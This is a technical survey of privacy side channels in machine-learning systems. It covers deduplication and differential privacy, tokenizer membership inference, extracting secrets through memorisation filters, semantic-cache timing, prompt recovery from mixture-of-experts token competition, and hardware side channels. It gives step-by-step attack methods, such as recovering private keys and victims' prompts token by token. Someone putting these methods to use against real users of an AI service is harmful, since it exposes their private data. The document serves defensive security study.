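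Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text, where deduplication usually removes any long enough string of tokens that appears twice. An attacker might know the wording of a medical form but not the diagnosis in it. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker chooses a different pair of unusual phrases and plants several passages between them, each containing overlapping pieces of the form with that diagnosis filled in. Only the passages with the correct diagnosis match the real form, so deduplication removes them and leaves their two phrases side by side. The trained model will then assign a higher probability to that pair of phrases than to the others.

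Some defences against malicious training data work in much the same way. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose updates look alike, because they may be one attacker using several accounts. An attacker who has photos of a particular person can join, train on those photos, and check whether the shared model improves on them. If it doesn't, the person is probably taking part too, because FoolsGold would have reduced the weight of both participants. This guess was right 85% of the time in a small test with five ordinary participants, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker without the side channel.

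### The effect on differential privacy

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A membership-inference attack's true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. If ε is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 2.7% of members, apart from δ. If ε is 7.5, the factor is about 1,800, and there is no effective limit at that false-positive rate.

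DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, limits each example's influence on each training step and adds random noise. Its privacy guarantee, ε, applies to two training sets that differ in one example, but deduplication can make them differ in many more before training starts. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of a CIFAR-10 image and then ran approximate deduplication. Two sets that had differed only in the target image then differed in 256 images. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records, so a stated ε of 1 might become an ε of 256, which gives effectively no protection.

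The attack's success across 128 trained models gave an estimated privacy loss of at least 7.5 for a stated ε of 1, at least 17 for 1.5, and at least 22 for 3. The largest figure deserves some caution, because an ε of 22 corresponds to a factor of more than three billion, and nobody can observe such a ratio by counting errors in 128 models. It has to rest on an assumption about how the attack's scores are distributed. The violation is clear from the argument about the datasets, whatever the exact loss.

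DP-SGD's guarantee holds for the dataset that remains after deduplication, but the people in the data need a guarantee for the dataset the developer collected. The privacy analysis would have to include the deduplication step to provide that. Filters that block memorised text undermine privacy more simply, because they use a list of the training data directly, and noise added during training does not hide what is on that list.

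Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Ten copies of a record weaken its differential privacy guarantee from ε to 10ε, so differential privacy works poorly on data with many duplicates. Without differential privacy, repeated text is the most likely to be memorised, and anyone can try to extract it after training. The side channel is harder to exploit because an attacker has to plant data before training and target a particular record. Memorisation is the larger risk for most developers, but those who promise a specific ε also need to account for the side channel.

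### Tokenizers and the context window

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes as tokens, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string becomes a token only if it is common in that text. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes "TheNitromeFan", the name of a Reddit user.

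If a company keeps its vocabulary secret, an attacker may be able to recover it by using the model's fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in. For example, suppose the window is 100 tokens and the service drops the beginning of any longer prompt. The attacker knows that "war" and "farin" are tokens and wants to find out whether "warfarin" is also one. The attacker sends a prompt that begins with "My favorite color is red.", repeats "warfarin" 75 times, and ends with "My favorite color is". The opening and ending take about ten tokens. If "warfarin" is one token, the whole prompt takes about 85 tokens and fits, so the model can see the opening and will probably answer "red". If it is two tokens, the prompt takes about 160, so the service drops the opening and the model has to guess the color.

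- If "warfarin" is one token, the prompt has about 85 tokens. It fits in the window, and the model answers "red".
- If "warfarin" is two tokens, the padding alone has 150. The opening sentence is no longer in the window, and the model has no way to know the colour.

An attacker can start from single bytes, test all pairs of known tokens, and build longer tokens from the pairs that pass. Debenedetti and colleagues needed about 820 million queries to recover GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way. Finding out how GPT-2 splits a given text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte.

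Few attackers would need this trick today. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and other large developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they pay for. Google's service also reports the number of tokens in every prompt, according to Google Cloud's developer reference page *GenerateContentResponse*. A published vocabulary can still leak information about the text used to build it.

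Tong and colleagues took 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the websites, and tried to identify that half from the vocabulary alone. Their best attack trains 96 shadow tokenizers on other random selections of websites, identifies tokens that appear only when a given website is included, and checks how many of them are in the target's vocabulary. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random website from the training set higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack reached 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for 200,000, the size of a recent OpenAI vocabulary. At the larger size, it identified 34.6% of the training websites with a false-positive rate of 1%.

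*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains why this works with a simple model. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and a username appears 700 times on other websites and 500 times on the target website. The username becomes a token only if the training text includes the target website. A common word such as "because" passes the threshold either way, so it doesn't reveal whether the website was included. A larger vocabulary has a lower threshold, so more of the rare strings become tokens, which fits the rise in AUC with vocabulary size.

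Jain and colleagues therefore measured how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens and compared this with the amount expected if the website had not been in the training data. This raised the AUC to 0.875 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, with at most 20 shadow tokenizers. The gain was smaller at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the largest vocabulary, their attack found 36.8% of the websites in the training data, slightly more than the earlier attack, but with the smallest vocabulary it found 23.5%, compared with 26.8% for the earlier attack.

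Removing rare tokens is the obvious defence, but it works only if many tokens are removed. After Jain and colleagues removed tokens that occurred fewer than 32 times, an attack adjusted to this defence still had an AUC of 0.877. Raising the minimum to 256 occurrences lowered the AUC to about 0.59 but removed roughly 115,000 tokens, and a smaller vocabulary needs more tokens to represent the same text. Deleting only the tokens that point to particular websites gave an AUC of 0.548 at first, but text from those websites then split into unusual fragments, and an attack based on these fragments reached 0.694. Randomising the order of token merges left the AUC at about 0.71, as one would expect if the leak comes from which tokens exist and not from their order.

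These attacks test whole websites, and they assume that the attacker can collect similar data and train tokenizers by the same method. The researchers tested tokenizers they had trained themselves, although Tong and colleagues found the same kind of distinctive tokens in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's vocabularies. Half of the candidate websites in the experiments were members. If only 1% had been members, about three quarters of the positive results at the 1% false-positive rate would have been wrong.

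### Filters that block memorised text

A common type of memorisation filter checks whether the model's next token would complete a sequence of, say, 20 tokens that also occurs in the training data. If so, it uses the most likely token that avoids the match. To check quickly, it stores the training sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one.

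Any 20-token sequence the system produces is therefore absent from the training data, although a slightly different version could still be there. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) discusses the limits of defining membership by such exact overlaps. An attacker can still use the exact-match guarantee to rule out a guess with certainty.

To confirm a guess, the attacker has to know that a missing continuation was blocked and not just unlikely. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can compare the output with and without it. Otherwise, the attacker can make the continuation very likely by repeating it in the prompt. To test for "ABCD", the attacker can use the prompt "ABCD ABCD ABC". A capable model will continue with "D", so if "D" does not appear, the filter has probably blocked it.

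Debenedetti and colleagues tried the attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter. They sampled changes from the history of tqdm, a popular progress-bar library, and checked whether Copilot would produce the added code with the filter on. Copilot produced the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, but from a smaller share of earlier ones. They concluded that GitHub had probably last collected the training data in October 2021, which was also the date for other OpenAI models.

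However, the attack measures what the filter's list contains, and that list may not be the training set. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) described the filter, introduced that June, as blocking suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. GitHub (2023) said that an updated version used an index of all the public code on its site. GitHub also offers this matching through Microsoft's Azure AI service, and an early version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Azure's code filter dated the index to 6 November 2021. The experiment may therefore have found the date of the index. If GitHub used the same copy of its public code for the index and the training set, the two dates would coincide and the original conclusion would also be right.

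The same attack can extract a text one token at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and 1,000 private keys for logging in to remote computers. To represent a system whose training data includes such keys, they placed the keys in the filter without training the models on them. The attack starts from the standard header of a key file, tests every possible next token, and continues with those that the filter seems to block.

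Each test was more than 99.9% accurate, but with over 10,000 possible tokens at every step, several wrong candidates still remain. The attack follows one candidate at a time, trying common tokens first, and backtracks when no continuation matches. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key for the two larger models and 376,000 for the smallest. The success rate was nearly the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as expected, since the secret was in the filter and not in the model. An attacker can therefore use a model to recover a key it never memorized, if the operator builds the filter from unfiltered training data.

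*Obliviate* (2025) reports that companies still rely mainly on output filters, and on training models to refuse, to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. The risk depends on the text a filter checks against. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares about 150 characters with an index of only public repositories, refreshed every few months. A match shows that the code was public when GitHub built the index, which is rarely a secret unless the owner has since deleted it. Copilot's coding agent shows matches with a link to the source instead of blocking them, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Microsoft publishes the date of its index, now 6 April 2023, so there is no need to infer it.

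Google's filter is harder to assess. Google Cloud lists "RECITATION" as a reason its Gemini models may stop, meaning that the output may repeat a source. This tells the user directly that the filter acted, whereas an attacker had to infer it in the attacks above. But Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output may resemble "certain data", which may or may not mean the training set. The signal is also noisy. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, one developer reported that long runs of "na na na" in audio transcriptions set off the filter, and another post said that the same prompt may succeed on a second try.

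### Filters that pool users' queries

The attacks described so far reveal training data or the contents of a filter's list. A filter that records queries can also reveal what other users have sent. Some defences record queries to catch attackers who submit many slightly altered versions of one image until a classifier gets it wrong. These defences store a fingerprint of every query and reject new ones that are too similar to an old one. They have to compare queries from all users, because an attacker could otherwise spread the work over several accounts.

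An attacker can find out whether somebody has submitted a certain image just by submitting it too. If the defence rejects the image, it has already recorded that image or a very similar one. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that they had submitted as ordinary users and 1,000 that they had not, and the attack classified all 2,000 correctly. The attack would produce a false positive only if the defence rejected an unrelated image, which its designers try hard to prevent because it would also annoy honest users.

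This published research defence was applied to an image classifier. It would not transfer directly to a chatbot, where many people innocently send the same short prompt. Keeping a separate record for each user would close the channel, but attackers could again avoid detection by spreading their queries across multiple accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones.

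A closer case for language models is a detector that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 to identify AI-generated text even after someone has paraphrased it. The detector stores everything the model has produced and searches the store for similar text. They acknowledged that anyone who can use it can also check whether the model gave a particular answer to somebody else. Separating the stored responses by user would defeat the detector's purpose, because it has to search all of them.

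### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores whole responses and reuses them for similar questions. The software computes an embedding of each new query and compares it with those of earlier queries. If an earlier query is close enough, the software returns its stored response within milliseconds, without running the language model. A prompt cache, by contrast, reuses only part of the model's computation and requires the beginning of the text to match exactly. Semantic caching is available commercially. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), which studies collisions between different queries in such caches, cites Microsoft's instructions for enabling it in Azure.

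If several customers share the cache, a fast answer suggests that somebody has asked a similar question. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that approximate matching, like exact matching, creates a measurable delay between hits and misses. Approximate matching also makes the attack easier in one respect, because the attacker does not have to reproduce the victim's wording. Someone who suspects that a colleague asked about taking ibuprofen with another drug can ask the same question about ten drugs and see which answer comes back fastest. Because the stored response was written for the colleague, it may also repeat details from the original question. But two questions that differ only in the name of a drug may be similar enough to share an entry, which would produce false alarms.

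*Mirage* (2026) tested three such attacks: detecting whether anyone had asked about a topic, picking the right topic from ten candidates, and picking it from all 40 in the experiment. Its defence flags rapid bursts of nearly identical queries and queries that differ only in one name or term, and delays the answers so that a hit looks like a miss. With the defence on, all three attacks did no better than chance, and the remaining timing difference was at most 5 milliseconds. The defence delayed none of the ordinary test queries, which covered paraphrased questions and questions on varied topics.

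The defence depends on the attacker having to try many candidates in a short time. An attacker with a specific suspicion could ask a single question, leaving the defence much less to detect. Separate caches for each customer would stop even this single-question attack, but the operator would then have to rerun the model whenever a second customer asked the same thing.

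## Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model can leak information through its own structure, as well as through the filters, tokenizers and semantic caches around it. Which experts run depends on the text, and in some designs tokens from different users compete for capacity in the same expert. An attacker can exploit that competition through the model's ordinary responses, or find out from the hardware which experts ran.

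### Routers, capacity and dropped tokens

In a dense model, a feed-forward network in each layer processes every token with the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with N experts, e_1 to e_N. A small network called the router takes the token's current vector u, computes a score for each expert, and converts the k highest scores into weights g_i. The layer's output is u + Σ g_i·e_i(u), summed over the k chosen experts. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token, so each token uses 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters.

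Some experts receive more tokens than others, which makes it hard to plan memory and computing time. Many implementations therefore give each expert a capacity, the largest number of tokens it accepts from one batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives the usual formula as k·C·B·L/N, where k is the number of experts each token is routed to, N is the total number of experts, B is the number of requests in the batch, L is the number of tokens in each request, and C allows for some imbalance. For example, if 1,280 tokens are each routed to two of eight experts, the average expert receives 320. Setting C to 1.25 gives each expert a capacity of 400.

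If an expert is full, the software either sends further tokens to another expert or drops them. A dropped token skips the expert and continues to the next layer through the "u +" part of the formula. The model still produces an answer, but applies less computation to that token.

In the design described so far, which engineers call token choice, each token picks its experts. Expert choice reverses this. Each expert looks at all the tokens in the batch and takes the K that score highest, where

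K = B·L·γ/N

and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens each, γ = 1 and eight experts, K = 32 × 40 × 1 / 8 = 160. Every expert handles exactly 160 tokens, so the load is perfectly balanced. However, a popular token may get several experts while another gets none.

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens. Alice's tokens score 0.81 and 0.40, and Bob's score 0.62 and 0.35. The expert takes the tokens that scored 0.81 and 0.62, so it drops Alice's second token. If Bob had written text whose tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20, the expert would have taken both of Alice's. Alice's output can therefore change with Bob's text, although neither can see the other's request.

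### Recovering a prompt from a tie

Yona and colleagues used this competition to recover a victim's prompt one token at a time. Suppose each token is one letter, the victim's message is "cat", and the attacker already knows it begins with "ca". The attacker guesses that the next letter is "t" and sends "cat" as a separate request, called the probe. A token's score depends on the token and the text before it, so the last letters of the two messages should get the same score if the guess is right, and will almost always get different scores if it is wrong.

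The attacker then makes the two letters compete for the last place in an expert. The rest of the batch is 29 blocking sequences and one long padding sequence, all prepared in advance. The blocking sequences contain many tokens with high scores for that expert, and the padding sequence increases L and therefore the capacity. Filling all but one of 160 places can take up to 159 high-scoring tokens, or five to six from each blocking sequence.

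The attacker submits the batch twice, once with the probe before the victim's message and once with it after. The expert takes the token with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it takes whichever token comes first in the batch.

| Score of the guess compared with the victim's token | Position of the probe | Attacker's guess | Victim's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Before | Kept | Dropped |
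| Higher | After | Kept | Dropped |
| Lower | Before | Dropped | Kept |
| Lower | After | Dropped | Kept |
| Equal | Before | Kept | Dropped |
| Equal | After | Dropped | Kept |

A wrong guess has the same outcome in both positions. With a correct guess, the expert keeps the attacker's token in one query and drops it in the other. The attacker can detect this in the response to the probe, without seeing the victim's response. After a correct guess, the attacker adds the letter to the known text and guesses the next one.

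The tie-break depends on the PyTorch function that selects the highest scores. On a GPU, this function ordered ties predictably only in lists of more than 32 entries, so the padding also has to make the list long enough. On a CPU, the order was inconsistent.

The result is hard to read from the response because the attacker sees only the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and these also change if other experts drop the same token or an earlier one. Yona and colleagues therefore used a local copy of the model to calculate the output for different combinations of experts and looked for the closest match to the response. Two layers of eight experts allow 2^16 = 65,536 combinations. To save time, they estimated the likely combination and tried only those that differed from it in at most four places, which left 2,517. Mixtral's full 32 layers would allow 2^256 combinations.

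In a test on the 1,000 most common English words, the attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 letters and 996 complete words, using about 100 queries per letter on average. The attacker does not know where the victim's token ranks in the expert's list, so each guess may need testing at several positions. A five-letter word needs at most 27 guesses × 5 positions × 2 queries = 270 queries per letter.

The experimental conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Mixtral does not use expert choice, so the researchers replaced its router, and they kept only its first two layers. The attacker considered just 27 characters, the lowercase letters and the space. Rounding the router's scores to five digits made ties more likely. As noted earlier, the attacker also had a copy of the model and controlled the batch. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the vocabulary, Mixtral's 32,000 tokens would raise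 the average from 100 queries per token to about 120,000.

Yona and colleagues called the attack infeasible against real systems, mainly because of the number of queries and combinations. They suggested several ways to make it more efficient, such as using a language model to propose likely guesses, or attacking the last layer, where the attacker might not have to work out the combination of experts.

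An attacker who suspects that the victim sent a particular text can check the complete guess with only two queries to the service, by testing its last token, whose score reflects everything before it. An attacker with a short list of likely prompts could therefore avoid most of the attack's queries, but would still need to control the batch.

### Making a victim's answers worse

The attack by Hayes and colleagues also exploits the experts' limited capacity, but to change the victim's output. They used token choice, in which tokens claim places in batch order, and put the victim's request last. The victim asked Mixtral to solve 1+1. The attacker controlled the other seven requests and changed their tokens at random, keeping changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert, which then dropped the victim's token, and the model's most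 likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The attack leaked nothing, since the attacker already knew the prompt and used the victim's output to choose the changes. It was also fragile. It worked when each expert could take up to 40% of the batch, but failed when the limit was 50% or when the victim's request came first.

Batch order also affects leaks. If the victim's tokens come first and fill an expert, that expert has no room for the attacker's later tokens, so the attacker's output depends on the victim's text. Token-choice routing with a capacity limit could therefore leak information in principle. Yona and colleagues suspected this but tested only expert-choice routing.

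### Which models drop tokens across users

The best-documented open models use token choice. Mixtral routes each token to two of eight experts, DeepSeek-V2 Lite to six of 64, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to four of 32. The tie-break attack as published does not apply to any of them.

Expert choice also has a drawback for chatbots, which generate text one token at a time. An expert compares tokens across the whole text, so a later token can displace an earlier one, but the model cannot account for tokens it has not yet generated. Yona and colleagues had to allow for this displacement because the unknown end of the victim's message could cause the model to drop tokens from the part they already knew.

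Token choice creates competition between users only if the experts have a capacity limit. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many mixture-of-experts models had such limits in training and deployment, but Mixtral's standard software had none, so they added one for their experiment. This required no retraining, so two companies could serve the same published weights and only one of them might drop tokens. Closed models are harder to assess. Google's Gemini 1.5, for instance, is a mixture of experts, but that is not enough to determine how Google routes tokens or whether requests compete for room. It is therefore unclear how many commercial services drop one user's tokens because of another's.

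### Batch size and independence in dense models

Yona and colleagues claim that a dense model's users are independent of one another. The model's formulas support this claim, but computers do not follow the formulas exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that a response can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

Rounding can make a model compute slightly different next-token scores for the same prompt at busy and quiet times. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Programs on a graphics processor, called kernels, divide long sums among many cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on the batch size, which varies with traffic. If two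 possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may choose a different one, which can change the rest of the response.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

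Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture of experts, but the effect comes from operations that dense models also use, and it appears even in a single matrix multiplication. The experiment also suggests that the server was not dropping tokens. Because the prompts were identical, their tokens would have been concentrated in the same experts, and a capacity limit would probably have dropped tokens from some requests and not others, but the responses were identical.

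Thinking Machines Lab say that the variation does not come from information leaking across the batch. For a dense model, this is true of the content of requests. If a victim replaces one prompt with another of the same length, and the number and length of all requests stay the same, the kernels add the numbers in the same order and other users' outputs do not change. But batch size is also information about other users. A change in one user's output could in principle reveal whether somebody else is using the service, or when their response ends. An attacker could probably learn the same thing more easily by measuring delays.

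Even if a mixture-of-experts model never drops a token, the number of tokens that an expert processes together depends on what everyone in the batch has written. If the expert's kernel adds numbers differently for 10 tokens than for 100, one user's text can slightly change another's scores. This signal would be much weaker than a dropped token, and neither paper tries to extract a prompt from it.

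### Seeing which experts ran

An attacker can also learn about a prompt without sharing a batch with the victim. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker runs a program on the machine that hosts the model. Its attacks rely only on different texts using different experts, so they don't require capacity limits or dropped tokens.

During prefill, the software gathers the tokens for each expert and processes them together. Someone monitoring the hardware can therefore see how many tokens an expert received, but not which ones. Ding and colleagues call this number the expert load. In a model that sends each token to two of four experts, for example, a nine-token prompt might produce loads of 7, 5, 4 and 2. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each of 26 layers, so one prompt produces 1,664 loads. Loads differed significantly on 353 experts between prompts about the common cold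 and haemophilia, and on 85 between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are closer in meaning.

Decoding reveals more because the model processes one new token at a time, so the observer can see which six experts in each layer handled that token.

Ding and colleagues found ways to obtain both kinds of information on ordinary processors and graphics processors. One method resembles the Flush+Reload attack on RSA. The attacker asks the operating system to move a piece of each expert out of memory, waits for the model to generate one token, and then times how long each piece takes to load. If a piece loads quickly, the model has just used that expert. On a graphics processor, the attacker instead clears the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that helps the processor find data in memory, and checks which entries the model has brought back.

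| Processor | Signal | What it shows | Agreement with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | Competition for cache space | Expert loads | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Ordinary processor | Reload time after removal from memory | Experts used for each token | 99.2% identified |
| Graphics processor | Thread counts from Nvidia's profiling tool | Expert loads | Correlation of 0.993 |
| Graphics processor | Reload time after clearing the TLB | Experts used for each token | 94.3% identified |

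The TLB method makes more mistakes because neighbouring experts share blocks of memory. If experts 60 and 62 are active, expert 61 can appear active too.

To turn loads into information about a prompt, the attacker runs the same model on thousands of known prompts and trains a classifier on the results. Ding and colleagues tried to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. With exact loads, taken directly from the model's software, the classifier had the following success rates:

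| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| Known template, about 50 tokens | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template not seen in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |

For DeepSeek with short, known templates, the result was 99.8%, and using the hardware signals in place of exact loads barely changed it. This is the paper's headline figure, but it comes from an unusually easy case in which almost everything but the illness is predictable. The free-text results better indicate how well the attack would work against a person describing symptoms to a chatbot. TinyMixtral leaks much less, probably because it has only four large experts per layer, which specialise less than DeepSeek's 64 small ones.

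The attack on responses recovered 92.8% of tokens on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU. These percentages overstate how much sensitive detail an attacker gets, because many errors fall on names and numbers. In sample reconstructions made from exact expert choices, "Four Seasons Hotel" became "Sixhour Hotel" and 1999 became 1989. Recovery also depends on the attacker's training text. An attacker who trained on general prompts recovered 79.3% of the tokens in medical answers, compared with 91.5% after training on medical text.

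Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied how much text an attacker could recover by knowing exactly which experts processed each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b chooses four of 32 experts, which can be done in 35,960 ways, so one layer reveals at most about 15.1 bits per token and all 24 layers reveal at most 363. Identifying one of 201,088 tokens takes at most 17.6 bits, so the expert choices could reveal the token even though choices in different layers overlap heavily. A decoder that processed each token separately identified 63.1% of them. One that processed sequences of 32 tokens together identified 91.2%, because the surrounding words helped resolve ambiguous cases.

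Nuriyev and Kulp did not extract these choices from hardware, and doing so for a prompt would be difficult because prefill groups tokens together. Their result applies more directly to a service that spreads a model across computers with different owners, where the owner of one computer might see the routing of every token. If the service logs expert choices, anyone who can read the logs could recover much of the text.

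The hardware attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine. On a CPU, that code must run on the same core as the victim and share the model's software library. On a GPU, the attacker needs the shared library and Nvidia's profiling tool. Three competing workloads reduced the share of experts correctly identified from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

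### Signals across GPU partitions

A cloud provider can try to keep customers apart by dividing the hardware. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one graphics processor into as many as seven partitions, each with its own computing units, memory and share of the cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found that a timing signal still crosses between partitions.

The signal comes from memory barriers, which make a processor finish certain memory operations before it starts others. On H100 and H200 GPUs, launching a kernel triggers a barrier, and a barrier in one partition slightly slows a particular kind of memory load in the others. An attacker can repeatedly time these loads to detect when the victim launches kernels. The attacker needs neither the profiling tool nor any data shared with the victim.

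Language models launch thousands of kernels in a characteristic pattern. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a dense model, the duration of decoding revealed the exact number of output tokens 97.4% of the time for responses of 30 to 100 tokens. Length alone could therefore distinguish many requests. To see whether routing leaked too, Gu and colleagues took a small mixture-of-experts model, Google's switch-base-8, and chose 20 prompts with the same number of tokens but different routing. A classifier told them apart with an F1 score of 99%. (The F1 score combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found.)

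This shows that routing information can cross a partition, but the result falls far short of reading an unknown prompt. The researchers chose the 20 prompts because their routing differed, and trained the classifier on measurements of all of them. The main attacks also assume that the victim's model handles one request at a time. Gu and colleagues consider this realistic for a small partition with light use, but acknowledge that larger batches would reveal only coarse information.

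On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier, so the attacks on language models fail. Nvidia told the researchers that its newer Blackwell processors isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal. Partitions may also leak through something other than barriers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes another channel between partitions on Nvidia's GH200, based on a shared hardware counter that tracks memory accesses. This channel reveals which language model is running and the lengths of its inputs and outputs.

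### Defences and their costs

The surest way to stop users' tokens from competing is to route each user's tokens separately. With expert choice, a 40-token prompt would get 40/8 = 5 places in each expert that no other user's tokens could take. This becomes awkward during decoding, when each request contributes one token at a time and the formula gives it an eighth of a place in each expert. Token choice without a capacity limit avoids the problem, but the server must handle uneven loads. In the earlier example of 1,280 tokens that each choose two experts, one expert might receive all 1,280 instead of the average 320.

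Adding randomness is an easier defense. Hayes and colleagues found that shuffling the batch, choosing experts partly at random, and allowing more spare capacity each stopped their attack, but they warn that none of these guarantees protection. Yona and colleagues also recommend randomness but did not test it.

Shuffling alone may only slow down the tie-break attack. With a correct guess, the probe would come first about half the time, so the expert would keep the attacker's token in about half the queries, whereas with a wrong guess it would keep the token every time or never. If everything else in the batch stays the same, ten queries would give a mixture of outcomes for all but 0.2% of correct guesses, so the attack would need about five times as many queries. Random changes to the scores or the capacity would be harder to remove by averaging, but they can also make the model's answers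 worse.

Batch-invariant kernels stop batch size from affecting the arithmetic. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 seconds without, or about 60% longer. The lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels, so the slowdown could shrink. The kernels would not stop experts from dropping tokens, and they might help the tie-break attack. Two identical pieces of text would be more likely to get exactly the same score, so an attacker would depend less on the rounding that Yona and colleagues added.

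None of these measures hides which experts ran. Running all the experts for every token would hide the router's choices, much as constant-time code hides the digits of an RSA key. But DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses six of its 64 experts, so the experts would do almost eleven times as much work, and the design would lose its main advantage. Ding and colleagues suggest measures that add less computation, such as running the experts in random order and blocking access to profiling tools and precise timers. Using fewer, more general experts should also leak less, but the model would perform somewhat worse. Nuriyev and Kulp simulated imperfect measurements by replacing some of the observed choices with random experts. Their decoder became less accurate but still worked.

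Blocking the profiling tool would not stop the attack across partitions, because the attacker only needs to time their own memory loads. Gu and colleagues suggest that a victim with two partitions could use one to add noise by creating random barriers. Programmers could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, but this would take considerable work.

Large batches make hardware attacks harder because an observer sees the combined load of many users. But if the experts have a capacity limit, tokens from different users in the same batch compete for space in them. An operator who uses batching to protect against hardware attacks therefore also has to ensure that the router never drops one user's tokens because of another's.

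## Sparse activation, token lookups and recurrent state seen through hardware

Mixture-of-experts models choose which large subnetworks to run for each token, and some serving systems make a similar choice on a smaller scale by skipping single neurons. Every model looks up its tokens in tables, many models that accept images cut each image into a variable number of pieces, and some recent models carry a compressed memory from one request to the next. Each of these designs affects what somebody can learn about a text or picture by monitoring the processor, the memory or the power supply.

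### Skipping inactive neurons

The feed-forward network in each layer of a dense model contains thousands of neurons. A matrix called the up projection computes a number for each neuron, and an activation function transforms that number. A second matrix, the down projection, holds a list of weights for each neuron. The software multiplies each list by its neuron's number and adds up the results. Some models use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron at zero contributes nothing to the sum, so the software can skip reading its down-projection weights without changing the result.

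In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the average neuron in sparsely activated models was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model. Skipping inactive neurons can make inference up to twice as fast. But the software then reads different weights for different tokens, which makes inference much less like constant-time code.

The researchers attacked PowerInfer, a serving program that skips inactive neurons, inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts such a machine's memory so that the cloud provider cannot read it, but the provider's host software still manages the memory and can block individual 4-kilobyte pages. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, the processor reports a page fault to the host. In Llama-2-7b, one neuron's down-projection weights take 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 8 kilobytes, which is two pages. A fault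 on either page shows that the neuron was active.

The attack has four steps:

1. The virtual machine loads the model from a disk that the host controls, so the host sees when it requests a particular neuron's weights. By blocking pages at that moment, the host finds out where the weights end up in memory.
2. The attacker picks up to 100 neurons in the first layer whose combined on-off pattern best distinguishes the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text, and blocks their pages.
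3. The attacker also blocks pages of program code that run between tokens. Faults on these pages show where one token ends and the next begins.
4. Later, the attacker uses a copy of the model to rank possible next tokens by their probability given the text recovered so far. The attacker computes the on-off pattern of each candidate in turn and accepts the first match.

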